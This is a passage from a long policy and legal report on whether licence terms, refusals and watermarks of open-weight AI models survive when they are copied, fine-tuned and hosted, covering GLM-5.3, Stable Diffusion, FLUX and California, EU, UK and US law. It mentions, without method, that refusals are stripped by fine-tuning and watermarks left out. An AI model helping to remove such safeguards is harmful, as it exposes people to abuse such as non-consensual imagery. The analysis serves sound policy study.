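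Z.ai had delayed the weights because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding security flaws. But the licence's $10 billion earnings threshold limits its review to companies that probably have security teams already, and excludes a criminal with a rented server. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason, and could conceivably insist that a cloud company screen requests. The licence doesn't require companies or people below the threshold to keep any safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

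Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", although the Chinese term has a meaning in Chinese law. The missing definition could matter to Hugging Face because Nvidia, which has announced that it will buy the company, earns far more than the threshold. Hugging Face also rents out servers on which customers run models, and the exemption for relaying requests would cover only part of that business.

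Z.ai's Hugging Face repository records the licence in its metadata, which gives the type as "other" and the name as "glm-5.3", and in a LICENSE file. Users don't have to accept anything before downloading. The model card, the description that most visitors read, has long footnotes on how Z.ai ran its benchmarks but no section on the licence, so anyone who copies only that description does not pass on the licence terms.

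Unsloth then made compressed copies. By 2 September these had 74,544 downloads, according to noze, compared with 94,403 for Z.ai's own files. Two clauses could concern Unsloth. One is the security review, which presumably doesn't apply to a company of its size. The other is MIT's ordinary condition that copies include the copyright and permission notices.

Unsloth's instructions are mostly commands for ten pieces of software. Several of these commands download and start the model in one step, without showing a licence or asking the user to agree to one. The only agreement in any of the commands is a flag that accepts the risks of a separate agent program. Someone who pastes a command from a forum may never see Unsloth's page or the LICENSE file.

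A user called Coder40-95 appears to have re-uploaded Unsloth's copy. The page repeats Z.ai's description, including the benchmark footnotes, and Unsloth's invitation to "Read our How to Run GLM-5.3 Guide!" Z.ai put no licence terms in its description, so the copied description has none either. The page lists Z.ai's model as the parent, so the recorded lineage omits Unsloth, even though Unsloth's text is still there. This copy is in the same legal position as Unsloth's. Coder40-95 must pass on the notice, and a cloud company above the threshold would still need the review, wherever it got the file.

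Other redistributors kept more. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* has a licence section that credits Z.ai and names the licence but doesn't give its terms. When Unsloth first uploaded an earlier model, the README of Unsloth's *GLM-5.1* was 24 bytes long and contained only the licence's name, MIT. The user mirxa2 duplicated GLM-5 as *X-5* and kept both the MIT label and Z.ai's introduction. Copying a whole repository tends to preserve its licence because the copier would have to delete it, which is also why copying preserved Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

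### How often the terms survive

Two studies from 2025 measured this on a much larger scale. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the traits of each fine-tune, including its licence, with those of its listed parent. Licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive licences or copyleft ones like the GPL, often in violation of the parent's terms.

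Laufer and colleagues rightly call this direction counter-intuitive, because someone who modifies a model can usually add restrictions lawfully but can't lawfully drop them. They also found that descriptions got shorter from parent model to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. A use restriction explained in the parent's description could therefore be missing from the child's, even where the licence label was still correct.

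A licence label is weak evidence of what the uploader intended. Someone uploading a first fine-tune may pick Apache 2.0 from a menu without having read Meta's licence. Meta's terms still apply, but the wrong label misleads the next person to use the fine-tune, who has no obvious reason to check the licence of the original Meta model.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from models into applications, auditing 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, restrictive clauses were lost because the application had a permissive licence. The researchers call this "license drift". They also built a prototype tool that encodes almost 200 licence clauses as rules, and report that it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

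The 35.5% figure probably overstates how many developers broke a licence. A program's code and the model it loads can have different licences, so a developer who releases a chat program under MIT hasn't necessarily put Llama under MIT. The figure is a better measure of how many applications fail to alert their users to the model's restrictions. People see the project's MIT label, and many will assume it covers everything they are about to run.

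The choice of model also matters, because a permissive licence has no use restrictions that could be lost when someone passes the model on. In the download records that Longpre and colleagues analysed, the most popular model created between August 2024 and August 2025 was DeepSeek-R1, which has an MIT licence and accounted for 2.8% of downloads. A new upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model whose licence has a full list of forbidden uses, came second with 2.4%.

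### Download approval

Some developers require people to accept the licence before they can download a model. To get a Llama model from Meta's own Hugging Face pages, a person has to log in, give some personal details and accept the terms. Meta then has a record of who agreed to what, which would help if it ever wanted to enforce the contract.

The approval requirement doesn't carry over to derivatives. It is a setting on one repository, and a fine-tune or repackaged copy starts in a new repository with the setting off. The licence may require the person who made the copy to pass on the terms, but not to turn the setting on. One of the ten most downloaded new models in Longpre and colleagues' records was a copy of Llama 3.2 converted so that web pages could load it directly into a visitor's browser, without the visitor applying to Meta for access.

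People who modify a model can also require approval for downloads when the original developer did not. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which forbids no uses. Someone later removed the model's refusals and put the result behind an approval form, and the person who compressed that version also kept a form. To download *GLM-5.2-Uncensored*, people must affirm that they are of legal age and that they won't use it for child abuse material, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to cause mass harm. The refusals worked on every copy, but the form reaches only people who download from that page.

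### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

An early dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 concerned ownership. On 20 October 2022 Runway, whose researchers had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that researchers at Runway and in Munich had created the model and that it was under an open licence. Stability AI withdrew the request the same day.

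Daniel Jeffries, a Stability AI executive, wrote at the time that the company was slowing its releases to do more about illegal uses. But Runway had published the model with the usual restrictions attached, and Stability AI didn't accuse it of breaking them.

Runway deleted its page in August 2024, but so many people already had the file that new uploads soon replaced Runway's. One of those uploads came second in Longpre and colleagues' records.

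Other developers have acted against copying. In March 2023 Meta had GitHub take down a program that downloaded leaked weights of the first LLaMA model. InsightFace's author had Hugging Face block an unofficial copy of the inswapper face-swapping model. Black Forest Labs has come closer to enforcing a use restriction. It wrote in the documentation for a FLUX model that it sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, but it didn't name any of them.

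No developer is publicly known to have sued a downstream modifier for breaching a use restriction or removing a safeguard. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, looked for such cases in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order over these terms, despite many open violations.

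They suspect developers have good reason to hold back. Copyright protects human authorship, and weights are numbers produced by an automatic process, so a court might find there is nothing to license. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the contract. Someone who clicked through Meta's form did agree, but it is much less clear what a person accepted by running a one-line command to fetch a copy of a copy.

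Software developers have a stronger legal basis for enforcing their licences than model developers do, because copyright clearly covers code that people write. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. FaceFusion's maintainers might therefore find it easier to enforce their terms against a fork than Meta would to enforce Llama's against an uncensored version.

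A developer also has to find out about a breach. Uploading a model with its refusals removed is visible, but most forbidden uses are private. For example, Llama's policy forbids impersonating people without their consent. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on the emails of two people from the published archive of the energy company Enron. The resulting models wrote plausible messages in each person's style asking a friend for money. In earlier work described in the paper, about 75 emails were enough for human judges to rate more than half of the imitations as genuine. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card costing around $1,200, and Meta would have no way of knowing about it.

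### Norms or blame

Supporters of use restrictions argue that they can work without lawsuits. A licence sets out what the developer considers acceptable, and in their view many people will comply, either because they want to behave well or because their employer's lawyers insist. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) puts the number of software and model repositories with such licences at roughly 40,000 by the end of 2023. That figure measures adoption and is little evidence of how many people obeyed the terms.

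Companies provide better evidence. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its generator soon after Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses, although nobody had sued. noze concluded that GLM-5.3's extra condition couldn't apply to an ordinary Italian company, but still advised recording it in a compliance register. A business this careful about a clause that doesn't affect it would probably take a filter requirement seriously.

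Critics reply that the terms mainly protect the people who write them. Llama's licence gives this view some support, since it makes users cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over what they did with the model. Similarly, the approval form for the uncensored GLM-5.2 lets the modifier point to the promise if someone misuses the model. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude usually can't enforce any of these agreements or roop's disclaimer.

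For hobbyists and anonymous uploaders, the critics are mostly right. The 2025 studies found restrictions disappearing on a large scale, and nobody seems to have faced consequences for it. Companies are different because they can be identified and have lawyers and customers. For them, a requirement to run a filter is more useful than another list of forbidden uses, since a company can show that its filter is on but can't easily prove that no customer has harassed anyone. A California law requires some developers to include a comparable term in their licences, for hidden labels on AI-generated media.

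Black Forest Labs has said that it may contact known users of one of its FLUX models at random to verify that they have a filter or a review process. It can check a company that advertises a FLUX service this way, but not someone running ComfyUI at home, even though the licence binds both equally.

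## What the law asks of people who modify, host or package models

Unlike a licence, which binds the people who accept it, a statute also binds those who modify a model without seeing the developer's terms, and public authorities can enforce it without waiting for the developer to sue. But legislators have mostly protected things other than refusals. California protects a hidden mark on AI-generated media, the EU and the UK prohibit some tools for making sexual images, and a new EU directive makes companies liable for harm from defective software. None of these laws forbids removing a chat model's refusals and uploading the result.

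### California's hidden mark

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and has amended it twice since. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for hosts. SB 1000 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) then changed who has to comply and what happens when someone removes the mark. SB 1000 became law and took effect on 30 September 2026, so most older descriptions of the Act are now wrong on both points.

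The Act applies to a "covered provider", which used to mean the maker of a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 deleted that threshold, so a covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can access in California. The definition seems to cover a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, though no court has decided how much someone must change a model to have produced a new one.

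Covered providers must put a "latent disclosure", a mark that software can read, into the pictures, video and audio their systems make or alter. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing and similar small edits don't count as alterations. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking the marks, or direct users to somebody else's.

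Text needs no mark, so the Act has almost no bearing on uncensored chat models.

The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which is a hard standard to meet with current methods. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, acknowledges that screenshots and file compression can strip a watermark. With an open-weight model, people can also leave out the step that adds it, as InvokeAI's team did with Stable Diffusion's watermark.

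The Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible, but doesn't explain how to judge feasibility when users hold the weights. A developer could argue that marking isn't feasible on a computer it doesn't control. A prosecutor could reply that the developer can at least supply marking code that runs by default.

### When someone removes the mark

The California Legislature's original *California AI Transparency Act* required a provider that licensed its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

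SB 1000 replaced the contract term with a notice. A provider must now tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the provider must, within 72 hours, either end the licensee's permission to use the system or notify the licensee of the breach and of what must happen next.

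A licensee who gets that notice has 96 hours to bring the system back into compliance or stop using and distributing it, including any copies and modified versions. The licensee must also report to the provider within those 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports having done neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a company is distributing a version of its image model without the marking code. The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice then, the company has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to restore the mark or withdraw its version.

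The law expressly doesn't require providers to monitor or investigate their licensees. A developer that never checks what others have done with its model may therefore never have to send a notice.

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day a covered provider is in violation counts as a separate violation. AB 853 had a special rule that let the authorities seek a court order and legal costs against licensees who kept using a system after losing their licence. SB 1000 drops that rule, which apparently leaves those licensees open to the ordinary penalty.

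### An open licence granted to everyone

The old duty to revoke a licence suited a contract between two companies much better than a model released under Apache 2.0. Anyone who downloads such a model receives the Apache licence. It is irrevocable unless the user brings certain patent claims, so the developer can't withdraw it when someone deletes a watermark.

In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking the legislature to change this part of the bill, which at the time still required providers to end a licensee's permission. The coalition argued that the requirement would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on open code and was unnecessary because the law already covered people who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, under which developers of open models need only describe good practice in their documentation.

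Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, called the objection misdirection. Kühn (2026) argued in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT plus the condition California wanted. Rights under the GPL already end automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. The GPL also requires people who can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations to stop distributing the software. Kühn added that the widely used AI systems weren't free software anyway, and that GitHub had named no model the law would block.

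Kühn is right that a developer can choose different terms for its next model, but people who already have a released model keep the permission they were given. This is true of Black Forest Labs' Apache-licensed FLUX models, so the problem was real, even though GitHub gave no example. And if the GPL requires everyone to stop distributing the software when there is a conflict, open-source developers had some reason to worry.

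The final law largely avoids the conflict by letting a provider send a notice instead of ending the licence. The developer of an Apache-licensed model can warn a modifier, wait for a report and, if necessary, write to the Attorney General. The statute itself requires the modifier to restore the mark. These provisions also partly address a complaint from TechNet, a technology industry group, which had told the committee that the bill made developers police other people's compliance.

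The arrangement still relies on knowing who the licensee is. A company that sells access to a modified FLUX model is easy to identify. It is less clear whether a username on Hugging Face makes someone "identifiable", or whether a message on a model's public discussion page is proper notice. The first notice, which comes with the licence, can probably go in the model's description. But Laufer and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get shorter as models pass between people, so people further down the chain may never see it.

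### Hosts from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, under California's AB 853, a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that fails to add the required marks. The law defines a hosting platform as a website or application from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, whether or not anyone pays. Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai seem to qualify, and a university's download page could too, since the law sets no minimum size.

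This rule originally covered only models from providers with over a million users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the rule now covers every image, video or audio model on a host, including new uploads from individuals in other countries.

Model weights usually don't mark their output, because the surrounding software does that. If a court treated bare weights as a system that fails to add marks, hosts would have to remove nearly every open image model they knew about. A milder reading is more natural, because the rule for hosts refers to the marks the Act requires, and the Act requires them only where feasible. On that reading, a host's clearest problem would be a model whose uploader openly advertises that the watermark has been removed.

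A host's duty will depend largely on how "knowingly" is interpreted. A developer that discovers an unmarked copy must contact the licensee and perhaps the Attorney General, but the Act doesn't require it to inform the host. The clause that frees developers from monitoring doesn't mention hosts. A cautious host might ask uploaders to confirm that their models add marks, which would take little effort but wouldn't catch uploaders who lie.

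Hosts also risk smaller penalties than developers. The clause that counts each day as a new violation lists covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but not hosts. A developer in breach for 30 days could owe $150,000. A host that left one unmarked model up for as long might owe $5,000, unless a court counted each download as a violation.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

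The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks.

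The original developer is clearly a provider, but the Act is vague about someone who fine-tunes the model and passes it on. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines under which such a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. They then have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

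The guidelines measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An annex gives two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. The other starts from the model's design. For an ordinary language model, it comes to roughly

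training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word.

Take Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- An uncensoring fine-tune on 500 million tokens, an invented but generous figure: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

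The fine-tune uses one ten-thousandth of the computing that would make its author a provider. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's number of parameters, so the computing can be compared by counting training tokens, and the author would need to train on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Automated removal of refusals typically takes even less computing, as does compressing a model.

Developers don't always publish enough information for such a calculation. If a modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of a fixed number instead. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (one third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models (one third of 10²³). The example is about 1,400 times below even the lower threshold.

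The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, but the figure shows how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

This threshold measures how much computing a modifier used, not how the modification changed the model. A company that uses a great deal of computing to train a model on Finnish law could become a provider, while a hobbyist who removes every refusal in an afternoon won't. The Commission's choice is defensible because computing is much easier to measure than danger, and few people would want to impose corporate paperwork on everyone who trains a model for a harmless purpose.

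Lowering the threshold at which someone who modifies a model counts as a provider wouldn't protect refusals. Most of a provider's duties concern documentation and copyright, and only providers of systemic-risk models have to reduce risks. Someone who became a provider by modifying an 8-billion-parameter model could file every required document and still publish the model without refusals.

### What open source excuses in the EU

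Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reports that the Commission also rules out models whose developers make money from them, for example by charging for commercial use. Models under a non-commercial licence, such as some FLUX models, therefore don't qualify. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't either, because its licence includes a security review for the largest companies.

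Collecting personal data from people who want to download a model also counts as making money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. This could affect download forms like the one Meta used for its older Llama models. A developer can collect names to discourage misuse, for example, without losing the exemption, but it can't use them for marketing.

A separate exemption frees open-source AI systems, meaning finished tools rather than the models inside them, from most of the AI Act. This helps the maintainers of programs like ComfyUI. But the exemption doesn't lift the Act's bans on certain practices or its transparency rules. The transparency rules include the EU's version of California's mark, under which providers must make AI-generated pictures, audio, video and text identifiable by software. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December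 to comply.

### The EU ban on undressing systems

On 2 December 2026, the EU also began to apply a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The part on non-consensual material covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in a sexual act, unless the person has freely and explicitly agreed to that particular material being made. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

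The ban also covers AI systems that aren't advertised for undressing, such as general image editors. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Of the laws described here, this one comes closest to requiring a filter.

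It is harder to say what counts as an adequate safeguard, since even a filter made for this purpose, such as the one for Hugging Face's image-editing demos, misses many disguised requests. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the ban, but the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news article. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidelines are final.

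The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model isn't a system until somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. A Hugging Face Space, which combines a model with a web page, fits the definition well. A LoRA for making fake nudes of a politician is a file that does nothing until someone loads it into a program, so its uploader can at least argue that the ban doesn't apply. A system also counts as being on the market only if someone supplies it, free or paid, in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares an undressing program might escape the ban.

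These gaps may be why a policy brief from October 2026 urged the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The count relies partly on pages that only put a member's name and portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, and on search results left over from deleted pages. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women.

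The AI Act regulates professional use and mostly doesn't cover people who use such a tool privately, so they are left to national criminal law. Under a 2024 directive on violence against women, EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalize sharing manipulated intimate images without consent where that is likely to cause serious harm.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to let people report illegal content. A host that knows about such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. A host that removes something must also tell the uploader why. If the person whose modified GLM-5.3 disappeared from Hugging Face in October lives in the EU, Hugging Face had to give that person a specific reason, but it did not have to give one to the journalist who asked.

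### Paying for harm

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. They can claim it under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which national laws must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files.

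Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who maintain an image interface in their spare time aren't liable under it if the interface lacks a filter. The exemption is less certain when a company pays the maintainers, as Hugging Face does for llama.cpp's founding team, because the company may have commercial reasons for giving the software away. A project that supplies free software in return for personal data can also count as commercial, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

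A company that builds a free component into a product it sells is liable for defects in that component, and the volunteers who made it are not. For example, a firm might sell a counselling app in Europe made from llama.cpp and an uncensored model from Hugging Face. If the app encourages a customer to self-harm and the customer is injured, the firm can't defend itself by pointing out that someone else removed the refusals. Hartford's advice to add an "alignment layer" before offering Dolphin as a service may therefore matter legally too.

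Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

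Removing refusals plausibly increases the risk. But OpenAI foresaw this change and warned of it when it released gpt-oss, so a company selling an uncensored version could argue that its modification was not substantial. A judge may reject that argument because it would give modifiers the most protection when the developer had given the clearest warning. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would probably still be liable as the manufacturer of its own finished product.

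It is unclear whether a woman shown in a fake nude could win a claim under the directive against the company that sold the tool. She doesn't need to have bought the tool herself, and a diagnosed psychological injury can count as damage. But she would have to persuade a court that an image editor without a filter falls short of the safety the public is entitled to expect. The new ban should help her, because courts must consider legal safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

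### British offences aimed at tools

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence applies to conduct after the relevant section comes into force. The definition of a tool includes programs and any "information in electronic form" that someone has made or adapted for creating such images. A set of weights or a LoRA is plainly information in electronic form, so the definition avoids the EU's difficulty with models that aren't systems.

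A general image model isn't covered merely because someone could misuse it, since its developer didn't make it for that purpose. GitHub's rule on deepfake software uses a similar test, but the penalty here is prison rather than a deleted page. Because the law also covers models "adapted" for the purpose, a person who retrains a lawful model to produce abuse images commits the offence. Someone who only repackages the retrained model would be supplying it.

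Developers also couldn't safely test whether a model would produce abuse images, because producing one is a crime even in a test. The government therefore provided for authorised organisations to run such tests under set conditions.

Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government had announced in December 2025 that it would also criminalise making and supplying undressing tools, and it used the same policing bill to do so. This offence, too, is aimed at tools made for that purpose, so a general-purpose front-end like AUTOMATIC1111 is a much less likely target than a website with an "undress" button.

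### American federal law

US federal law in this area mostly concerns images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made fakes that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Shultz and colleagues note that new British rules set the same deadline, while the EU has no fixed one.

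The Act doesn't mention models. If a woman finds a LoRA of herself on a model-sharing site, she can demand the removal of any sexual sample pictures on the page. But the Act gives her no right to have the LoRA itself taken down, because it isn't an image, and anyone who downloads it can make more such pictures.

Federal law on child abuse material also covers computer-generated images that look real, and obscene drawings and other obscene depictions of minors. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man over images they said he had made with Stable Diffusion. The charges concerned the images and what he did with them, and nobody charged the people who wrote the software. A person who knowingly helps someone else commit such a crime can be prosecuted, but publishing a general-purpose program without a filter falls well short of knowingly helping.

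### Duties by role

A person or company can have several roles. Hugging Face, for example, hosts files, runs Spaces on its servers and employs maintainers, so it has to check more than one row of the table below. The British offences in the table apply to anyone, whatever their role.

| Role | California (pictures, video and audio) | EU | UK and US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Add marks where feasible, offer a checking tool, tell licensees their duties, and act within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with less paperwork for open-source models; risk reduction for systemic-risk models | UK: don't make or supply a tool built for child abuse images or for undressing adults |
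| Modifier | Restore the mark or stop within 96 hours of a notice; perhaps a developer's full duties too | A model provider's duties only above the one-third line; liability for substantial changes to products supplied commercially | UK: don't adapt a model for child abuse images |
| Repackager | The same as a modifier if the copy loses its mark | Usually none from compression alone | UK: don't possess or supply a model made for child abuse images |
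| Maintainer | Unclear for a program that comes without a model | Most open-source programs are exempt, except from the ban and the marking rules; no product liability outside commercial activity | UK: don't make or supply a program built for either purpose |
| Host | From 1 January 2027, don't knowingly offer a system that fails to add required marks | Accept reports, act on known illegal content, and give uploaders reasons for removals | US and UK: remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, if the service is one the rules cover |
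| Commercial operator | Add marks if it produced the system; keep them working if it licensed the system | Safeguards against sexual images without consent, marks on output, and liability for defects, including those in free components | US and UK: the same 48-hour duty if it publishes users' images |

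## Safeguards built into the weights

Developers can also protect a model without relying on packagers, hosts or courts, by leaving out a harmful ability before release or making it hard to restore. Refusal training does neither, because it teaches a model to decline requests it could still fulfil. Anyone who removes the refusals can then use the ability. If the model never learned the relevant material, the person modifying it has to train it on that material first.

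### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried to keep sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, three months after the first public version. The training pictures came from LAION, which also had a classifier that scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. The developers kept only pictures that scored below 0.1, a setting that Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* calls conservative.

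Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave child protection as the reason for removing NSFW images from Stable Diffusion v2. A model that has learned to depict both children and pornography can combine the two, even if none of its training images did. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote on Discord, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

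Some users accused the company of censorship. The group Unstable Diffusion planned a Kickstarter campaign for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Users also had other complaints. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Mostaque said this came from switching to a different model for interpreting text, and that nobody had filtered the artists out. The backlash is therefore a poor measure of how much users minded losing nudity.

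Within weeks, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) conceded that the filter had also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made good pictures of people harder to produce. For version 2.1, the developers raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so the filter removed only pictures that the classifier was almost certain were sexual. A picture with a score of 0.4, for example, would have been removed for 2.0 but kept for 2.1. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content, though some sexual pictures with scores below 0.98 probably got through.

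The developers trained 2.0 further on the less filtered pictures instead of starting again from scratch. For the smaller of the two main versions, this took 220,000 steps on top of the original 1.4 million. A step is one adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. Users could do something similar on a smaller scale. Mostaque had told critics that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people could top as they liked.

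Few people seem to have fine-tuned the 2.x models to produce sexual content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" and counted more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models, 128 for the 2.x models and over 300,000 for SDXL, the next generation. Low overall use of version 2 could explain its low count, but it also had by far the lowest ratio of sexual to non-sexual fine-tunes. The paper reports a strong association with filtering but notes that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may have contributed.

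The filter probably made version 2 a poor tool for pornography. It did much less to reduce pornography made with Stable Diffusion as a whole, because people could keep using version 1.5, which Stability AI couldn't recall. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on research from the Stanford Internet Observatory that found newer versions much harder to misuse, while an older one was still built into other applications and was the most popular for explicit images. A case study by the child-protection group Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), found that 1.5 was also still the most popular base model among people who sexually abuse children. In spring 2025, version 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, nearly three times as many as FLUX.1-dev, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

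### The same choice in newer image models

Black Forest Labs, founded by researchers who had helped create Stable Diffusion, filters nudity, pornography and known child abuse images out of the training data for its FLUX models. It then trains the models further to suppress particular concepts. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how an outside company, Cinder, tested five FLUX.2 models with about 3,800 prompts, with people labelling the results. Some prompts used only text to ask for an illegal image, while others included a photo and asked the model to undress the person or make them look younger.

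The five models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight image models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The extra training had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and published them to promote its models. Still, its competitors' poor results are plausible, because most image-editing models readily undressed a woman in Bouchaud and Semenzin's tests.

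Cinder tested the models as Black Forest Labs planned to release them. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests couldn't measure how well the safeguards would survive a fine-tune or a LoRA, though it expects them to be harder to get around than those of other models. This limit matters because the company also encourages people to modify the models. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* recommends that version for fine-tuning and LoRA training on limited hardware. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, which announced a successor in October 2026, also offers a base model for fine-tuning.

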